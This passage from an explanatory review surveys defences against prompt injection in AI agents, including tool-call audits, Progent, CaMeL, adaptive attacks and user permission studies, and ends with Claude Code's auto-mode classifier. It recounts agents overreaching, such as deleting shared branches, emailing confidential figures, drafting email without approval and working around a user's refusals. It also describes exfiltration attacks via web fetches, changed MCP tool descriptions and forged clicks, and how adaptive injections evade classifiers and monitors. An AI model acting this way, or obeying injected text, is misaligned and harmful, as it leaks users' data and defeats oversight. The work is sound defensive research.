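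| Checks | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
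| Tools, arguments and order, local reads and web fetches exempt | 5.8% | 26.8% | 17.5% |

The list of tools accounts for about four-fifths of the protection. Argument limits then cut the remaining attacks by more than half without blocking any more tasks, but they double the share of tasks in which someone has to review a call.

The order check is not worth adding to the other two, because it prevents only another 2.3% of attacks and nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks that the audit blocks. Agents often do legitimate steps in a different order from the plan, which caused 26 of the 35 false alarms in the development tasks.

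Even the tool list blocks some legitimate work. The average plan allowed about four of the 11 to 28 available tools, and in 15% of the harmless runs the agent needed at least one tool that the plan had left out. A better planning model might reduce that share, but allowing extra tools to avoid blocking useful work also gives an attacker more tools.

### Why a web fetch is not a harmless read

Many of the false alarms came from lookups in the user's own data. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and counted 44 as local reads, which look up the user's own data, such as mail, files and bank records. Another 24 write something or act on the outside world. Shavit then let all local reads through the audit, reasoning that an injected lookup does no harm until the agent acts on the result, and the audit still checks those actions. With the order check off, this reduced the share of blocked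 tasks from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the attack success rate stayed at 4.3%.

The remaining tool fetches a web page. The address it requests can carry data out, as in ShadowLeak, even though a fetch looks like a read. When Shavit exempted web fetches as well as local reads from the full audit, the attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

Exempting local reads is safe only if data can't leave without a further tool call. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the reply, so a check on tool calls would not have stopped it. Shavit acknowledges that an attack that leaks data through reads alone would get past the audit. A product that displays images or links in its replies would also need an output filter.

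The audit also relies on the requester being legitimate. If a thief takes over the user's account and asks for the salary file, the plan will permit the tools for fetching it. In Shavit's test, the audit's verdicts did not help detect such a takeover.

### A second look at flagged calls

Shavit also had a second model, GPT-5.2, review the calls that the audit had flagged or blocked. GPT-5.2 receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the call under review, and can run small calculations, such as checking whether a recipient's name appears in the request. It doesn't receive what the tools returned, so an instruction planted in an email can't reach it directly. If its answer is unreadable, the call stays flagged.

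With the order check off and local reads exempt, this model approved 7 of 28 harmless calls that the audit had stopped, and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the share with a block fell from 9.2% to 7.9%. These figures come from one plan per task, while the table averages three plans per task. Each review took about 3.6 seconds, which adds little delay overall if most calls don't need a review.

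The model is cautious partly because it lacks information. It is shown the address the agent is about to write to, but not whether that address came from the user's contacts or from a stranger's email. An attacker can also influence the arguments the model is shown, and could try to include text that persuades it to approve the action. Shavit told the model to treat arguments as untrusted but didn't test such an attack.

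### Is the extra machinery worth it?

The old tool filter did surprisingly well in the same comparison. On the 76 tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded against it (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 9.3%), and the agent finished 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% when it had no defence. Shavit's best compromise, with argument limits and exempt local reads, let through 4.3% of attacks (2.1% to 6.8%). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

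The audit appears to reduce usefulness more than the filter does. Shavit estimates that an agent under the audit would finish 61.4% of harmless tasks if only blocked calls cause failure, and 48.7% if flagged calls do too. But these estimates come from replay, whereas AgentDojo's developers ran the filter with a live agent. A live agent that finds a tool missing may complete the task another way, but a replay has to count that task as a failure. The same limitation may make the audit look safer than it is, because an agent following an injection could also try another way. Shavit doesn't claim that the audit is better than the filter.

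For developers, this suggests starting with the simple filter and adding argument limits to the few tools that can send data or spend money. They could probably leave the order check out of most agents.

### Progent's rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on tool arguments and lets its rules change during a task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow Slack messages only to alice". Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

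Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in a certain email. A model writes the first rules from the request alone, and they allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting the posts to that name.

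Progent treats these two proposals differently. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P′* take effect automatically only if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

which means that they allow nothing the old rules refused. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Limiting the Slack posts passes the test. Adding the Slack tool doesn't, so it needs approval from a person or from a standing rule. If one of the recent emails then contains an injection and the model proposes a rule for sending mail to the attacker, that also needs approval. An injection therefore can't widen the agent's powers unnoticed, even if it fools the model that writes the rules.

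On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in usefulness. The initial rules, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the updates widened the agent's powers, so a person would rarely have had to decide whether to allow one.

Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% by automatically approving every widening, to imitate a careless user. In that setting, the solver's test prevented nothing, and the result depended on the model rarely proposing a harmful rule. When a person reviewed the first rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports live AgentDojo runs in which no attack got past Progent. The agent still finished 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks while under attack.

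Shi and colleagues are more critical of the tool filter than Shavit is. In their tests it noticeably reduced usefulness, which they attribute to the filter either removing a tool or allowing every use of it. Shavit's figure comes from public logs of one version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks, with a confidence interval for usefulness of 59% to 80%, so the two results may not conflict.

Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the rules or that only affect the agent's text. For instance, if the task is to choose a product, an injection can still promote the attacker's product.

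### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Some attacks use the same tool that the user's task needs. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The agent has to be able to send mail, and the request doesn't give the address, so a plan written in advance can't fix the recipient. An attacker who wrote that email could supply a different address and receive the reminder. Shavit's plans left the arguments open in 61% of their steps.

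CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with this by keeping track of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle the request:

1. A first model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: get the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
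2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The email gets a label that marks it as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools, so an injection in the email can't make it call one.
4. The address inherits the email's label, because the program derived it from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule for the send-mail tool. If the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

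Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split alone stops an injection from choosing the tools, but the injection can still change the address, so CaMeL adds the labels.

The labels can't show whether an address is genuine. If Bob has a new address that appears only in the email, CaMeL has to ask the user, just as it would with the attacker's address. Willison worries that users will have to write and maintain the rules for these checks, and that people who are asked too often will approve everything.

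Tallam and Miller, who didn't develop CaMeL, give its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Later tests suggest that the rate depends heavily on the model and the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's rules halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports very few successful attacks on CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, but the agent also left the user's task unfinished in many of the test runs. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the number of completed tasks.

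Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to write its program before it receives any data. The right program depends on the format of each tool's output, such as whether a calendar tool returns a list of names or a sentence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers have to add a description of each tool's output before CaMeL works reasonably well. This takes little work, and they need to do it only once for each set of tools.

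The protection also depends on how strict the rules are. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data. CaMeL let through 23.1% of them with its normal rules and none with strict rules. The other defences in that comparison let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. In one, a program tests a secret, such as whether a bank balance exceeds some amount, and changes a variable only if the answer is no. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the answer is yes, the variable stays unchanged and unlabeled, so a later step can use it to reveal the answer. Proofs about these labels can rule out such gaps.

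### An old agent and a familiar attack

Most of these figures come from agents that are now out of date. Shavit ran a small live test with a current model, GPT-5.2, on ten tasks with two attacks each. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. Shavit didn't test the audit live because there were no successful attacks for it to prevent.

Twenty runs are too few to show that the agent is safe. If attacks worked 10% of the time, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 20 independent runs. The test also used AgentDojo's standard attack, which has been public since 2024. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think that developers have probably trained many newer models on this attack. If so, a model's resistance to it is little evidence that the model would resist a new one.

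In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A program or a person wrote an attack, checked how well it worked, kept the best versions and tried again. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

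One of the defences was Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and which Microsoft also uses. AgentDojo's standard attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had similar success against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both defences try to influence how the model reads the text, so an attacker can look for wording that influences the model more strongly.

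Limits on tools should hold up better than classifiers against reworded injections, because no wording can give the agent a tool that has been removed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including Progent and CaMeL, with a program that rewrites an injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the program raised the success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, from 0% to 28.0%. Against Progent, which restricts tool calls, it reached 7.7%, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence.

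CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. PIGuard and another text classifier removed so much harmless content that the agent lost between a quarter and a half of its usefulness, and they still let more attacks through. However, a determined attacker would try more than six rounds.

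These tests also give the attacker a fixed goal. A real attacker who guesses that the agent can only read mail and post to Slack could choose a goal that needs only those tools. AgentDojo pairs goals with tasks regardless of which tools the task requires, so its averages probably understate how often an attacker who picks goals to suit the agent's tools would succeed. Shavit didn't test any adapted attacks.

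### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo's tasks also favour defences that plan ahead. Li and colleagues counted only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan because of something it learns along the way. The outside text the agent reads also contains few harmless instructions, so a defence can ignore all of them without making the agent much less useful. In ordinary use, an agent asked to buy a pair of shoes may reach a checkout page that tells it to log in first, and it may then need to fetch a code from the user's mail, which the request didn't mention.

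Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks of this kind, covering shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and paired them with 560 attacks. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Harmless tasks finished | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
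| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but turned out to be essential. CaMeL's fixed program couldn't respond to anything unexpected. Progent can change its rules, but with so many tools, its small mistakes added up until it had blocked almost everything useful. It did better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the agent finished 25% of the tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask left tasks unfinished. The results therefore don't show how many more tasks the agents could have finished if a user had answered their questions.

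The vaguest requests are the most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests state everything, some leave out details such as an amount, and some leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. When the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document, the agent can mistake an attacker's instruction for one of them.

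Progent kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for all three groups. Ma and colleagues explain that on many of the open tasks its rules allowed only reading, so an attack that needed to change something failed however it was worded. But the same rules stop the agent from carrying out a user's to-do list if it requires more than reading. AgentDojo has few such tasks, so this barely affects the average. A user who delegates this way every day would have to approve new permissions much more often than in Shi and colleagues' measurements, where 6% of updates needed approval. Each time, the user would have to judge whether the request came from their own list or from a stranger.

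## What people approve when Claude Code asks for permission

Progent, CaMeL and many commercial agents ask the user when their rules can't determine whether an action is safe. This protects users only if they read the requests and refuse the dangerous ones. Much of the evidence on how people respond to these requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works on a programmer's files and normally asks before it changes them or runs a command.

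### How an approval becomes a standing rule

Claude Code does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can do nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard. Before each tool call, a program outside the model compares the call with the user's permission rules. According to The Prompt Shelf, a guide for developers, it applies them in a fixed order:

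1. If a deny rule matches, the program refuses the call.
2. If an ask rule matches, it asks the user.
3. If an allow rule matches, it runs the call without asking.
4. If no rule matches, the type of tool decides. Claude Code reads files freely but asks before it runs a command or edits a file.

The user can approve the call once, refuse it or, on many prompts, choose "don't ask again", which creates an allow rule. A rule for a shell command is permanent but covers only that command in that project, while a rule for file edits lasts until the session ends. Anthropic says Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit.

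Users who write rules by hand don't have that protection. For example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` permits every shell command that begins with "python". These commands can run any Python program, including one that deletes files, contacts a server or starts any other command. A rule that seems to cover one tool therefore permits almost anything in practice. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says an organisation can store its rules with a project's code and distribute them to all its developers, so one person's careless rule can remove the prompts for everyone.

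Users can also turn the prompts off in a mode called bypassPermissions. Anthropic notes that deny rules still work in this mode, so users can still forbid particular commands in advance.

### What the approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

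The 97% approval rate can't show by itself whether users refuse dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user refuses 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. Their overall approval rate would be 96.9% if they refused every dangerous command and 97.0% if they approved every one.

The rejected plans are better evidence because they show that people read some of what Claude Code presents to them. But users may reject a plan because they would have designed the software differently, and a single command gives them less to disagree with.

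Anthropic's data on settings show more directly that people avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything; otherwise about half of them did, or a quarter of all active users.

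The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% excludes commands that run under these settings, because nobody sees a prompt for them, so the share of all commands that run without objection is probably higher.

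### One dangerous command per tester

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

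The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

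With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate runs from about 12% to 16%.

The table also suggests that these testers would have been a poor backup for the check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, which brings the total blocked to 943 and raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder than the rest for people to recognise as dangerous.

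Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because the earlier ones were harmless. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it came late mainly for testers who clicked quickly, some of them would have missed an early one too.

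### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had little reason to be careful, because nobody's files were at risk. Approving a destructive command may be reasonable in a disposable environment, but a programmer who did so at work would lose their own code. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

Anthropic built the check, designed the comparison and published the result in an announcement that the check would become the default. It hasn't published a list of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they were unusually easy for the check to catch. The comparison also doesn't show how much harmless work the check would block.

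The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command among routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how often programmers do so in their own projects. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which suggests it expects them to catch more than one danger in seven there.

### When people can tell what an action does

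People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions during a day that included email and an airport trip. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. The assistant took these extra actions on its own, without an attacker involved.

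The 34 participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The prompts explained each action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount of money involved.

Yan's test was easier than Anthropic's in at least two ways. A request to post publicly that the user is travelling is much easier to understand than a shell command. More than a third of Yan's prompts also deserved a refusal, so participants had little chance to learn to treat every request as harmless. The result is therefore compatible with the 13.6%, but it shows that a low rate isn't inevitable when people approve actions one at a time.

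Yan also had 35 participants set their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table gives the share of extra actions that participants approved when asked.

| Action outside the user's request | Asked about every action | Asked under their own rules |
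|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

Many people would consider the airport call helpful, even though nobody had requested it. Excluding that call, people who were asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the extra ones.

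Setting rules made people less protective. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group were approved automatically by an "allow" rule. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky cases, but Yan didn't test whether this was the reason. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited more people for this group only.

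A third group of 44 participants saw only the actions that a model had flagged. They received 10 prompts instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 concerned extra actions. They blocked 53.9% of these, slightly less than the participants who were asked about every action. Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more critical of those that remain, at least over a session of a few minutes.

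### Which requests programmers read

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because a new request arrived every ten seconds.

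About 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they don't expect. About 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. More than half said they would never grant administrator rights, and 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. But 82% said they were more likely to approve requests in an isolated environment, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic's test environment made its testers less careful.

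These results come from volunteers, recruited partly through Reddit and LinkedIn, who described their own habits and probably overstated how careful they are. If asked, Anthropic's testers might also have said that they examine dangerous commands closely.

The programmers' priorities protect better against accidents than against data theft. Almost all (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access, which can't damage their files. But the GitHub leak depended on reading private repositories. A request to read a folder may not reveal that the folder contains a password, so someone who would never knowingly share sensitive data can still approve the request. By default, Claude Code doesn't ask before it reads a file.

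One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach, such as anything that needs a certain password, and not only the latest command. They also want prompts to show whether an action can be undone, so that users can focus on those that can't.

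### Sharing data with an agent that asks for too much

People can judge a request only if they know what the task requires. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 205 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share certain data with a tool, for example to book a flight. Their options were to always share, share this once, refuse this once or never share.

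In 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every question warned that the assistant might do this, and participants had already answered questions about their privacy concerns. Even so, 97% of them shared more than necessary at least once.

They were much more cautious with data they recognised as sensitive, sometimes too cautious. When a task required a social security number or passport details, they withheld the number 46% of the time and the passport details 54% of the time. But they unnecessarily shared the name of a workspace, as in Slack, in 89% of cases, so they would rarely stop an attacker who wanted data that doesn't sound private.

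Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data they thought some of the tasks needed. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, compared with about 38% when they correctly saw that it didn't. Explaining why a task needs the data might therefore help, but only if the explanation is true. An agent following injected instructions could give a convincing false one.

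The scenarios were fictional, so participants risked nothing by sharing, and they may be more careful with their real passports. But they also received repeated warnings, which is more than most products provide.

Wu and colleagues propose reducing the number of prompts with a model that predicts each user's answer. Their model's predictions matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. But participants often shared too much, and a model that accurately predicts their decisions will approve the same oversharing. Salerno and colleagues argue that when a user approves a long series of requests from a coding agent, the user may be tired or in a hurry rather than willing to give the agent permanent permission.

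### A narrower way to say "always"

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents relied either on frequent prompts or on automatic decisions that users could hardly see or control.

ChatGPT's normal chat mode prompted users about every action covered by a permission and gave them no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and wrote afterwards that it had inferred permission from the user's request.

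Michael and Roesner also found that permission could be hard to withdraw. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, they couldn't revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the access, but a reopened one still had it. Only 6 of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke their permissions. The products may have changed since, but a person who clicks "always" by mistake needs a way to revoke that permission.

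*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that lets people grant lasting permission within limits. ConLeash describes each tool call by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. When users approve a call, they can choose how far the approval extends. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within those limits in all four respects.

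Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for a price list. If the user chooses an ordinary "Always Allow", they approve the search tool, so the agent can later search their whole home directory without another prompt. ConLeash lets the user approve searches in the sales folder only, and prompts the user again if the agent then tries to search the home directory.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people who had used AI agents. Before the test, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Each person then completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond the user's request, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

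Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had a limit, which reduced the risk. About 42% of tool calls ran under an earlier approval, which saved effort. All but one participant preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

The 13.3% is surprisingly low, given that 13 of the 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. One of the researchers supervised each session by video, which probably made participants more careful than usual. The sample is also small, and the comparison mainly shows which buttons people pressed, not whether they would notice an attack when ConLeash prompted them about it. People who approve prompts out of habit can also approve a wider limit without considering it.

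In another test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. A standing "Always Allow" stopped none of them because it permits every later call to the same tool. Claude Code's automated check stopped 6, since it looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has approved. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291.

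A call that goes beyond an earlier approval isn't always harmful, and Li and colleagues counted these calls using their own definition of a limit. ConLeash also needs a language model to describe each call, which takes nearly five seconds unless the result is already stored. If the description is wrong, ConLeash applies the user's limits to the wrong action.

Participants could also write absolute prohibitions, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The failures came from vague requests like "don't touch my photos", which could mean that the agent shouldn't delete them, edit them or even look at them. A clear prohibition holds even if the user later approves a prompt they should have rejected.

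### A tool that changes after approval

Even a careful approval can become outdated. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does and how to use it. Whoever runs the server can change that description at any time, including after the user's approval, so the description is also untrusted input.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration of this by Invariant Labs. A server offered a harmless tool that supplied a random fact each day. Later it changed the tool's description to include instructions about a different tool, which the user had connected to WhatsApp. The agent followed the instructions and sent the user's message history to the attacker.

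The malicious tool's original description was harmless when the user saw it, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. The agent misused the WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to trust, and didn't need to call the malicious tool. Approving the WhatsApp tool didn't limit it to a specific message or recipient.

An agent's developer could store a copy of each tool's description when the user approves the tool. If the description later changed, the agent would disable the tool until the user had seen the new version. This would stop the attack from taking effect silently. But honest developers update their descriptions too, so users would receive more prompts, and many would approve the changes without reading them. The comparison also wouldn't detect a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description.

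### Clicks that no user made

A confirmation step also has to verify that the click came from the user. In May 2026, Manifold Security told Anthropic that Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser, accepted forged clicks. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click to start a task as if the user had requested it. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the flaw was still in the current version in July.

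The attacker couldn't give Claude arbitrary instructions, because Anthropic had already restricted such requests to nine built-in tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The attack also worked only if the user had installed a malicious extension that could run on Claude's website, so an ordinary web page couldn't carry it out.

By default, the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Constantin reports that Manifold rated the flaw critical in that mode and high otherwise. The confirmation step helped only users who had left it on and would wonder why Claude was asking about a task they hadn't started.

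Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and closed it because an earlier report covered the underlying problem. As of 14 July, the company had neither released a fix nor responded publicly. Approval boxes don't protect users if other software can click them. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that extensions could do this in another Anthropic product.

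## How Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which lets Claude Code users leave permission decisions to a second language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a middle path between approving every command and turning the prompts off. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan if the user had a recent version.

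Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four dangers the check is meant to catch: prompt injection, an agent that does more than the user wanted, an agent that misjudges what a command will affect, and a model with goals of its own. Anthropic tuned the check mainly for overreach and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. In one example, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Whatever the cause, the check's remedy is to block the action.

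### Which actions the check reviews

Auto mode handles the agent's input and its actions separately:

1. A scanner examines what each tool returns, such as a file or a web page, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an injection, the scanner adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. The text itself still reaches the agent.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, ordinary code applies the user's permission rules. It also lets through a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files.
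3. Edits to files inside the project run without a review, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control.
4. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and changes elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode sends edits to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, to the classifier even when those files are inside the project. It also suspends very broad allow rules, such as those for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

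The classifier is a Claude model with a written policy. In March, the policy had more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, disabling security logs and skipping a required review. By default, the classifier trusts the project's repository and treats almost everything else as external, so a company has to describe its other servers and storage before the agent can use them freely.

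The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. Most calls pass here, so the check stays fast and uses little compute. If the first answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

Much of that reasoning is about what the user has authorised. The policy treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. For some actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, even an explicit request isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

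### Why the classifier doesn't read what the agent read

Like the reviewing model in Shavit's audit, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a server "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier sees that the agent is trying to send passwords to an unknown server and that the user didn't request this, but it doesn't see the file's excuse.

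Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, because reasoning that led the agent to a bad action could mislead the classifier too. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the number may have come from a search or the agent may have made it up. CaMeL's labels would show the number's source. Auto mode instead blocks some actions it can't verify. For example, it blocks certain forced deletions when the target appears only in the output of an earlier command, until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

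Anthropic says the classifier now also reads the project's instruction file, which contains conventions such as "never force push". Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier gets this fact without reading arbitrary text from the project.

Even when hostile text is kept away from the classifier, the classifier's failures aren't independent of the agent's, because the text can take over the agent, which writes the tool calls that the classifier reads. Anthropic added the input scanner for this reason. Auto mode also reviews tasks when the agent delegates them to another agent, which would otherwise receive them as if they came from the user.

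### What happens after a refusal

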